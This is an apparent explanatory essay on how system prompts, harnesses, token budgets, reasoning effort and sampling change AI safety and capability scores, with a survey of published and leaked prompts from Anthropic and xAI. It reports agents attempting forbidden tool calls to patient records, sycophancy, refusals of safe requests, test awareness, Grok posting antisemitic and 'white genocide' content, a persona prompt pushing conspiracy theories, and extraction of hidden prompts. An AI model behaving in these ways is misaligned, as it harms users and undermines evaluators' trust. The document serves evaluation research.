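For agents, a few sentences in the prompt can change what the model does as well as what it writes. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools for work in fields such as medicine and finance, then asked them for things they should not provide, such as patient records. Every model had the same basic system prompt with one of three endings. The neutral version added nothing. The safety version told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. The third version told it to call tools proactively. The table shows the share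 of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call, with about 756 runs behind each figure:

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Every model did better with the safety ending, and GPT-5.2 improved by 42 points. A tester who used only one of these prompts could describe GPT-5.2 as fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on which one. Claude's rate varied by 21 points across the three endings, compared with 57 for GPT-5.2. Cartagena and Teixeira take this to mean that Claude's safety comes more from training and GPT-5.2's more from the prompt.

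The researchers' own data suggest another explanation. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, so an agent that did nothing passed. Under the neutral prompt, Claude called no tools in 74% of runs. When the researchers counted only runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24% of those runs.

The same problem explains DeepSeek's odd result. DeepSeek used tools less when the prompt encouraged more tool use, and using them less raised its score. Among runs with at least one call, its three rates were 14%, 19% and 22%, a range of 8 points instead of 29. The results don't establish that the safety ending led any of these models to distinguish permitted calls from forbidden ones, although an agent that leaves patient records alone does prevent harm, whatever its reason. A hospital would also want to know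 whether the agent still did its legitimate work.

### Small effects and small samples

Changing the system prompt doesn't always change measured behaviour. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse facts they remember about a user, for example by flattering that user's views. Its main experiments used a shortened version of ChatGPT's system prompt. To check whether this choice affected the results, the researchers also tried Gemini-style and Claude-style prompts on 50 samples. GPT-5.2 failed the sycophancy test 58% of the time with all three prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast failed every time.

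This result is reassuring for testers who cannot get the exact prompt of the product they are studying. But a model that already fails every time cannot score worse, and a change of a few points could easily go undetected with 50 samples. The researchers also removed instructions unrelated to the test and compared three general-purpose prompts. An instruction aimed directly at sycophancy or memory might have had a much larger effect.

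In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) found that well-meant general advice can make a model worse at specific tasks. Commey tested two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with prompts written for each task, then added generic rules and a new system prompt. Llama's success rate fell from 100% to 90% at extracting data and from 93.3% to 80% at answering only from supplied documents, but rose from 53.3% to 66.7% at following instructions.

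The percentages make these changes look bigger than they are. There were 20 extraction tasks and 15 of each other kind, so each of the three changes comes from just two tasks. Commey ran each task five times in a follow-up, but the model gave identical answers each time at a temperature of zero, so the repeats don't show how it would do on other tasks.

The follow-up also tested the system prompt and the generic rules separately. The system prompt alone changed nothing, while the rules alone, which Commey placed in the user's message, caused the whole drop in extraction. He blames the rules and not the system prompt, but this holds only for extraction. Success with the supplied documents fell, and instruction following improved, only when both were present, so testing one addition at a time would have missed these effects.

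Older research asked whether it matters where a piece of information appears. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, told six models from 2024 that they were talking to a member of one of 50 groups, such as Christians or union leaders. They put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message, then asked the model to describe each of the groups. For each described group j, they measured how much the negativity of the description depended on the audience i:

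B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij

Here s_ij is the negative sentiment of the description, as scored by another program. The average of B_j over all the described groups was higher when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user message, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, with practically no difference for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of serving the status quo when the audience in the system prompt was a socialist, and of lacking courage when it was a nationalist. When the same information came from the user, both audiences got neutral descriptions.

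However, the two versions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message stated only the user's identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction alone could have led Claude to write like a socialist or a nationalist. The study shows that an instruction to adapt to an audience can produce biased descriptions, but it does not show that the same words are more dangerous in a system prompt than in a user's message.

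### Two changes to live products

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", according to its explanation, which Neumann and colleagues quote in their study of what system prompts contain. OpenAI then withdrew the update.

For a short time, the prompt changed while the model stayed the same. OpenAI evidently thought the edit helped, but "much of the negative impact" is the company's judgement, not a measured rate. The withdrawal suggests the edit was not enough. An outside tester who examined the updated model without ChatGPT's prompt would have missed any effect of the edit. Neumann and colleagues observe that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of how their prompts affect behaviour.

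In July 2025, soon after xAI changed Grok's system prompt, Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X and called itself MechaHitler. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, at first suspected that the cause was two instructions in the prompt xAI had published, one to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and one not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

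xAI removed the second line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July, according to Neumann and colleagues. On the day the similar line appeared, Willison reported that xAI's own account blamed different text, including a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. That text was not in the published prompts. xAI's willingness to restore a version of the line that outsiders suspected fits with this account. Neumann and colleagues instead report that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" to the prompt, an explanation that xAI had given for a separate incident in May.

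The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a prompt alone could not explain what happened, because a small change to the system prompt would not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison added that even if the new lines did set off the posts, that would suggest a looser approach to safety at xAI.

The objection is partly persuasive. Grok 4.20's audit and *Mind the GAP* both found that the same change of prompt can affect one model far more than another, so the model's training must matter as well. But Bicking's claim about other models is an impression. Testing it would require running the complete prompt, including the unpublished lines, on Grok and several rival models. The test would also need to include the posts that Grok was replying to, since hostile users may have provoked some of the worst answers.

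### Which effects are large?

Scores also depend on how the tester grades the answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one Claude Sonnet model as the judge and gave it 12 versions of its grading instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure accounted for most of the variation. Comparing system prompts with the same judge and grading instructions avoids much of this problem, but scores from two studies may differ by 20 points only because their judges differ.

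| Change to the prompt | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety ending, GPT-5.2 | 42 points more runs without a forbidden call | Agents may simply use tools less |
| Security-oriented system prompt, two Gemini models | Recall up 32 and 37 points | False alarms may rise too |
| Honesty instruction, Grok 4 Fast with reasoning | Lying down 26 points | The instruction closely matches the test |
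| Override that encourages misuse, Grok 4.20 | Cooperation with misuse up 14 points | Number of scenarios not stated |
| "Refuse" instead of "answer" prompts, average model | About 7 points more refusals of unsafe requests and 3 points more of safe ones | Little data on leading models |
| Generic rules and system prompt, Llama 3 8B | Two tasks lost out of 20, and two out of 15 | Too few tasks |
| ChatGPT-, Gemini- or Claude-style prompt, GPT-5.2 | No change in sycophancy | 50 samples and shortened prompts |
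| Group identity in the system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bias measure up 0.335 | An added instruction |

The large effects come from instructions about the behaviour being tested. The honesty result for Grok 4 Fast is the most convincing example, because xAI changed a few sentences, used 1,000 questions and reported the rate before and after the change. Replacing one general-purpose prompt with another seems to matter much less. A tester who lacks the product's exact prompt should therefore worry most about instructions on the topic of the test, such as crisis guidance in a test on self-harm.

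Effects on ability are harder to judge because Grok 4's virology gap is unexplained and Commey's results cover only a few tasks. None of these comparisons removes a complete production prompt from a current leading model and reports how its safety scores change.

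## How much do tools, effort and sampling change the results?

A tester who copies a product's system prompt word for word can still get different results than the product's users do. Tools, harness, token budget, reasoning effort and sampling settings also affect what a model does, and small differences can add up over the hundreds of steps in a long task.

### Why the harness matters on long tasks

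A model retains no information between calls, so at every step the harness resends the conversation so far, including earlier commands and their output. This text must fit in the context window, the most text a model can process at once. An agent attacking a simulated network may run hundreds of commands, and their output eventually fills the window.

What happens then depends on the harness. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for coding tasks, ends the attempt. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, compact the history, replacing older messages with a shorter version that keeps what the agent still needs, such as passwords it has found and routes it has already tried. Retries can also change the results. If a command times out at step 60 and the harness stops there, the first 59 steps are wasted, whereas a harness that returns the error to the model lets it try something else.

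OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, when the harness used compaction. OpenAI plots the success rates, but its text doesn't state the size of the gain. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study by Lewis in which a package of context-management features nearly doubled a small model's score when the context window held only 20,000 tokens. The benefit should be smaller when the whole task fits in the window.

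A large effect also appeared on CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton University had tested models in CORE-Agent, a harness it built so that it could easily swap one model for another. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran several Claude models in Claude Code. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

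| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that Opus 4.5 also scored 33% in a general-purpose harness, so its score ranged from 33% to 78% depending on the harness alone. The best result was also the cheapest, at $87 for the whole benchmark compared with $169 in CORE-Agent. A tester who used only CORE-Agent would have ranked Opus 4.1 above the newer Opus 4.5.

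The benchmark has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.5's gain amounts to 16 tasks, far more than luck could easily explain. Opus 4.1 lost only four, which could be chance. The team suggests that the newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

Fixing errors in the benchmark raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code further, to 95%. The team had marked some correct answers wrong, for example because of tiny rounding differences, and one task had become impossible. Nobody noticed most of these errors when the benchmark was new, because the best models scored about 20%.

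### Is a new harness different from a second run?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that results like these are typical, and that on long tasks the choice of harness often changes scores at least as much as the choice between comparable leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when run in Claude Code instead. On a smaller coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

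Many such figures come from single runs, and a second run of the same setup would also give a different score. Bjarnason and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, ran unchanged setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores also depend on how well the tester connects a harness to the benchmark. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

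Liu and Han therefore compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one. They tested seven models, from small Qwen models to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 others. On the hard tasks, the seven models' average scores differed by at most 1.5 points between any two harnesses. Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of those tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

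Some combinations of model and harness did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other harnesses. Many of the model's replies hit the output length limit, and OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue cut-off replies. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

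These findings are compatible with the CORE-Bench result. Liu and Han compared popular coding tools on the work they are made for, while CORE-Agent was a research harness designed to suit many models. The choice between good harnesses may matter little, but testing with a poorly suited one can greatly understate what a model can do.

Other comparisons of established harnesses also found modest effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks in three harness settings. Each model's best score out of three runs changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking stayed the same. The average of the three runs changed by up to 0.055, for Kimi K2.7 Code, so the harness mainly affected how consistent the model was. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, found that the harness had a modest effect on quality but a substantial effect on running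 time.

Liu and Han also cite the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim as a general rule. It doesn't refute the claim, which covers only models of similar ability, because the twelve models probably include some weak ones.

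The effect of the harness also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. It estimates agreement at 0.852 on the hardest version of CORE-Bench but only 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. The uncertainty is large (0.004 to 0.577 for the browsing test), but a ranking of browsing agents from a single harness is still weak evidence about the models.

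Stronger models may be less sensitive to the harness, though the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) used seven harnesses and found that models with higher average scores varied less between them on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73). Average score had little relationship with variation in the share of tasks with full marks (+0.16).

### What an extra tool can do to a score

A tool can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, they downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the internet. A user's agent with web access would also find the fixes for these old bugs, so the offline score understates how often the product would succeed on them. But the online score would greatly overstate the model's ability to repair a bug that nobody has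 fixed yet.

More tools don't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%. This may be because each tool adds a description for the model to read and another option it can choose wrongly.

### Token budgets

A token budget limits the total amount of text the model can read and write in one attempt. When the budget runs out, the tester normally records a failure, even if the model was close to finishing. A small budget therefore hides abilities that take many steps to use.

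In an example OpenAI cites from AISI's cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. AISI measures progress on these ranges by the number of steps a model completes, so the gain probably means that models got further into the attack, not that 59% more attacks succeeded.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a related experiment with Irregular on smaller tasks. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a compaction tool so that they could make use of them. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget B added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate s:

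s(B) ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. On the same trend, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so the main expense is repeating it over many tasks.

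Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a small budget can make progress between generations look slower than it is. AISI cautions that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity, and that METR's results suggest it doesn't hold for all software tasks.

A low token limit can still be useful for comparisons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness to track progress over time. AISI accepts that this understates what models can do, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizon. With the limit, GPT-5.5 fully solved five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

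### Reasoning effort

The budget limits how much a model can do in an attempt, and reasoning effort affects how much of that budget it uses. At higher effort, a model can check its work, consider alternatives and call more tools. This should help most when the model knows enough to find the answer but tends to make mistakes along the way.

xAI gives scores for Grok 4.6 at two effort levels on several benchmarks, and Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at two levels on a test of long coding projects:

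| Model and test | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, CursorBench (coding) | 69.9% at "high" | 70.8% at "xhigh" |
| Grok 4.6, DeepSWE (coding) | 65.9% at "high" | 67.0% at "xhigh" |
| Grok 4.6, CADBench (3D design) | 87.8% at "high" | 88.4% at "xhigh" |
| Grok 4.6, EEBench (circuit design) | 53.0% at "high" | 60.0% at "xhigh" |
| GPT-6 Astra, Snorkel AI's strict measure | 14.8% at "medium" | 16.3% at "xhigh" |

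Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Astra's gain is three more stages solved out of 196, at almost three times the cost ($3.87 per stage instead of $1.33), and the two runs used different versions of Codex. The gain on EEBench is larger and moves Grok 4.6 from behind Claude Fable 5 at "high" to ahead of it at "xhigh".

Effort can affect a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. In Apollo's tests, Astra showed signs of test awareness more often at "max" effort than at "xhigh", so a propensity test at one effort level may not predict behaviour at another.

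OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots many results as curves across effort levels instead of giving single scores. It also reports results under both two-hour and six-hour limits for one test, in which models turn known flaws into working attacks. It is hard to tell which point on a curve matches a consumer app, because the default effort levels that OpenAI and Anthropic publish apply to their APIs, and an app can use a different level or let the user choose.

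### Temperature and random seeds

Because sampling is random, a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested several models on the same prompts, using five random seeds at each temperature. A seed is a number that determines the software's random draws. Depending on the model, 12% to 24% of prompts at a temperature of 1 got a refusal under some seeds and compliance under others.

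At a temperature of zero, where the software should always pick the highest-scoring token, the results for 5% to 12% of prompts still flipped. Rounding in the graphics chips that run the model is probably the cause. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. Grading errors by the judge caused at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5. Since at most about 12% of prompts flipped, the test must have used at least about 650 prompts.

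The models consistently refused most of the prompts and switched between refusing and complying mainly in borderline cases. Raising the temperature made their decisions less stable but did not steadily raise or lower the overall compliance rate. Two tests of the same model could therefore produce the same refusal rate even if the model refused different requests in each.

Ability scores also vary from run to run. In Bjarnason and colleagues' ten reruns on SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Testers can no longer change the temperature on several leading models, so repeating the test is often the only way to learn how much its results vary.

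### How many attempts does a rare answer need?

Suppose a harmful answer appears with probability p each time a tester sends a prompt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99^100), and needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance. Even after 100 attempts without a harmful answer, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A single run at low temperature is especially likely to miss a rare harmful answer.

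The formula fails when the attempts are not independent or p varies between them. At a temperature of zero, 100 attempts may produce nearly the same answer 100 times, as Commey's repeated runs did. p can also differ between prompts. If half of a set of prompts never produce the harmful answer and the other half do so 2% of the time, the average p is still 0.01. But 100 attempts on one randomly chosen prompt will find a harmful answer only 43% of the time.

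According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of expert-level cyber tasks on a single attempt in AISI's tests, and 90.5% within five attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 66.7% chance of success, the model would be expected to solve 99.6% within five. The margins of error are wide, but the shortfall is probably because the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

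Attempts can also affect one another, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next try. But in a live product, repeated attempts may expose the attacker, since OpenAI has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. A tester whose access bypasses those systems would overestimate how much an attacker could achieve by trying again.

Scoring rules can hide the number of attempts. In OpenAI's cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. Under that rule, a model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass 56% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would still fail 19% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario called Firewall Evasion, the newer GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it, which may reflect luck more than ability. There are only 15 scenarios, so each one changes the overall pass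 rate by 6.7 percentage points.

Results on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack in AISI's tests, are also hard to interpret because there were so few attempts. Published accounts give GPT-5.5 one, two or three successes in ten attempts. Different versions or budgets may explain the variation, but so could chance, since a model with a constant 20% success rate would get between one and three successes in ten attempts 77% of the time.

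### What a report should state

OpenAI's list of details for evaluation reports covers the main parts of the setup, including the budget and the number of attempts, but the evidence on harnesses and sampling suggests more specific entries. A report should give the harness and its version, the tools and internet access, and what happens when the context window fills up or a reply is cut off. It should also state the effort level, any sampling settings the tester changed, how many times the tester ran each task, and whether the score counts one successful attempt as a success or averages several attempts. If the report credits a harness with a gain, Liu and Han recommend showing the gain alongside the difference between two runs of the same harness.

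Zhang and colleagues would accept a comparison of models only if the tester runs all of them in one disclosed harness, or runs each of them in several harnesses and reports how much each factor contributes to the results. The second design is more informative but multiplies the number of test runs.

Nobody appears to have systematically counted how many published reports include these details, but people who run evaluations describe the record as poor. Zhang and colleagues write that developers and testers rarely disclose the harness, and the HAL team observes that most published results for models leave it out. AISI says that some organisations now report their token, turn and time limits, but that the practice is "not yet consistent". Even detailed disclosure can leave readers unable to judge how much scores vary between runs. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the cost and number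 of runs for each of its 49 entries, but 47 of them rest on a single run.

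## What do published system prompts reveal, and what do they leave out?

Testers can't report or copy a system prompt that the company keeps secret. Of the nine companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their deployed models. Both companies leave out text that an outsider would need to rebuild the product.

### Anthropic's record

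Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. It keeps old versions online, so anybody can compare the instructions for one model with those for the next. Simon Willison has turned the collection into a public archive that marks every added and deleted line.

Comparing published system prompts can explain changes that an outsider might otherwise credit to the model. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports a new section on disordered eating. If a user shows signs of it, Claude should give no precise guidance on nutrition, diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation, not even targets meant to help. If a tester ran CCDH's questions about eating disorders on both models in the Claude app and Opus 4.7 did better, the reason could be better training, the new instruction or both. Running the questions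 through the API would compare the models without that instruction.

Other lines fill gaps in a model's knowledge. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president, because the model might otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has more recent training data. In August 2026, Willison quoted a longer notice from the prompt for Claude Opus 5. It explains that US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and tells Claude not to deny this. A tester who asked Opus 5 about the suspension through the API, without the notice or web search, might get a wrong answer that app users would not.

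Rules deleted from a system prompt can matter as much as rules added to it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics or draw well-known characters. Anthropic added these rules within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. He also had an OpenAI model summarize the changes, because he didn't trust Claude to summarize its own instructions. According to that summary, Anthropic dropped rules that told Claude not to thank users for reaching out or invite them to keep talking. CCDH counted similar invitations in its test of GPT-5. If someone repeated that count on both Fable models in the app, the deleted rules could account for part of any difference.

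### The text that Anthropic leaves out

In May 2025, Willison reported that Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The Future of Life Institute found that this was still true in 2026. The Claude app listed 23 tools when Willison asked for them in April 2026, including web search, weather, sports data and a search of past conversations. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for its agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

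Readers can misinterpret the text that Anthropic publishes because they can't see the rest. The Claude app has a tool that lets the model end an abusive conversation. The published prompt for Fable 5 told Claude to give one warning before using it. The prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool, so a reader might think that Anthropic had removed it. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model described detailed rules for its use, including several attempts to redirect the conversation before a warning. It explained that the app adds separate blocks of text after the core prompt, depending on which features are on. Other blocks cover memory, web search, citations and file creation.

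A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but Anthropic has since confirmed that the published text is incomplete. In November 2026, Anthropic stated on its page that it publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. The page did not include this statement in October, so earlier readers may have assumed that every chat used the published text.

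If the woman had web search on in the Claude app, even the simple question about ibuprofen came with a system prompt that outsiders can't look up. A tester who wants the app's prompt to match the published one should turn web search off, but still can't be sure that a particular chat uses the published version.

API calls don't include the app's system prompt, so Claude's answers about itself are less detailed. In May 2025, when Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, it answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic.

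### How much longer are the leaked prompts?

Leaked copies give a rough idea of how much is missing. People extract system prompts from products and collect them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked or reconstructed. For five Claude models, they could compare a leaked prompt with the published one:

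| Model | Published prompt | Leaked prompt | Share of the published text found in the leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 words | 17,501 words | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 words | 14,190 words | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 words | 21,177 words | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 words | 24,784 words | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 words | 23,425 words | 38% |

The last column is based on how many of the overlapping five-word sequences in each published prompt appear word for word in the leaked copy. On average, the leaked prompts are 6.6 times as long as the published ones.

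Most of the extra text concerns tools. Patsakis and colleagues used a simple program to sort paragraphs by topic. It assigned 57.2% of the words in the leaked prompts to tools and protocols and 8.9% to safety policy. In the published prompts, the shares were 17.1% and 34.5%. Someone who read only the published prompts would therefore overestimate how much of the full text is about safety.

The leaked prompts still contain more words about safety. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives about 1,800 words, compared with about 1,060 in the published prompts. The published prompts may leave out several hundred words of safety instructions. This estimate is rough because the program put only 35 of 48 sample paragraphs under the right topic, and the check that found this was also automated.

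The leaked prompts could also contain errors. The high overlap for four of the models shows that the leaked copies are mostly accurate where outsiders can check them, but the unpublished part could still be incomplete or partly invented. The low overlap for Sonnet 4.6 might mean that the copy is poor or came from one of the versions Anthropic doesn't publish.

Researchers disagree about whether to use leaked system prompts. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts from the user's point of view, relied on leaked and community-disclosed prompts. It compared copies of the same product's prompt in different collections and found high overlap. This overlap is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because collectors can copy from one another. *AISPA* acknowledges that a leak shows only what a product used at the time, and that its sample may overrepresent products whose prompts are easy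 to extract.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used only official system prompt text. Of the five products studied, the researchers could quote prompts for Claude and Grok but not for GPT-5 or two versions of Gemini. They therefore called the prompts' contribution to the differences between products "underdetermined".

### The Grok incident of May 2025

xAI started publishing its prompts after a scandal. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. In one case, reported in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then went on about attacks on white farmers. When users complained, it sometimes apologized and immediately returned to the subject.

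Two days later, xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company also promised stricter reviews, so that no employee could change the prompt alone, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

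xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt shielded Trump and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, from accusations of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) dates this incident to February 2024, an error that the institute corrected in its 2026 index.

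The best-known version of the May instruction, which comes from Grok itself, tells the model to accept "white genocide" as real and to reflect this view even in answers to unrelated questions. That fits what users saw. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes the text in *Make The Prompt Public* but warns that Grok may have hallucinated it. The group adds that some people suspect the instruction reached Grok through another tool rather than the system prompt. In that case, publishing the prompt would not have exposed it.

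### What xAI's repository leaves out

xAI's repository contains prompts for Grok on its website and on X, for the bot that replies to posts, and for a feature that explains posts, as well as the text that xAI adds to API calls. Anyone may reuse them under an open-source licence. The history of changes can be informative. In July 2025, for example, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. xAI then published a new instruction, quoted by Willison (2025), to base answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

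However, xAI updated the repository by hand, so the published text could differ from the live prompt. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts that month, it blamed lines that had never appeared in the published history. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called the manual process inadequate and proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Automatic updates would also record unauthorised changes, which the person making them is unlikely to publish.

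The published files are also templates, and software fills in or removes parts of them for each chat. The first prompt that xAI published for Grok 3 mentions web search unless the variable disable_search is on, and includes instructions about memory only if enable_memory is on. The repository shows the text attached to each variable but not the variable's value in a particular user's chat, so a tester who rebuilds the prompt has to guess that value. Two independent on/off variables allow four versions of a prompt, and ten allow 1,024. Some variables are easier to fill in, such as the current date and time in Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1.

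Some of xAI's prompts may never have been in the repository. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes prompts that outsiders could read through Grok's website, including one for a therapist persona and one telling Grok to convince users that conspiracy theories are true. The Future of Life Institute lists no persona prompts among the repository's contents.

The repository also appears to be out of date. xAI added templates for Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, dates the last update to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a profile of the repository from the end of May 2026, also puts the last change about six months earlier and rates the repository's responsiveness as "inactive". No later update is known, although xAI may have made one since June. The repository therefore probably lacks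 the prompts for Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026.

In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. xAI had also published Grok's prompts, but its repository had not changed for about four months, so it was already a poor guide to the current Grok.

xAI has been more open about its coding agent, Grok Build. In July 2026, users discovered that the program could upload entire directories from their computers to xAI's storage, including password databases. xAI disabled the uploads and released the program's code, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reported. The code includes the prompts. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the release, the main prompt does not ask for secrecy. The prompts for sub-agents, which handle parts of a task, do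 tell the model not to reveal its instructions, although anybody can now read them.

Even the complete code doesn't determine how the program behaves. Huxiu reports that xAI stopped the uploads with a setting on its own servers. An outsider can see in the code that the program checks this setting, but xAI can change the setting without releasing a new version.

### OpenAI, Google and the rest

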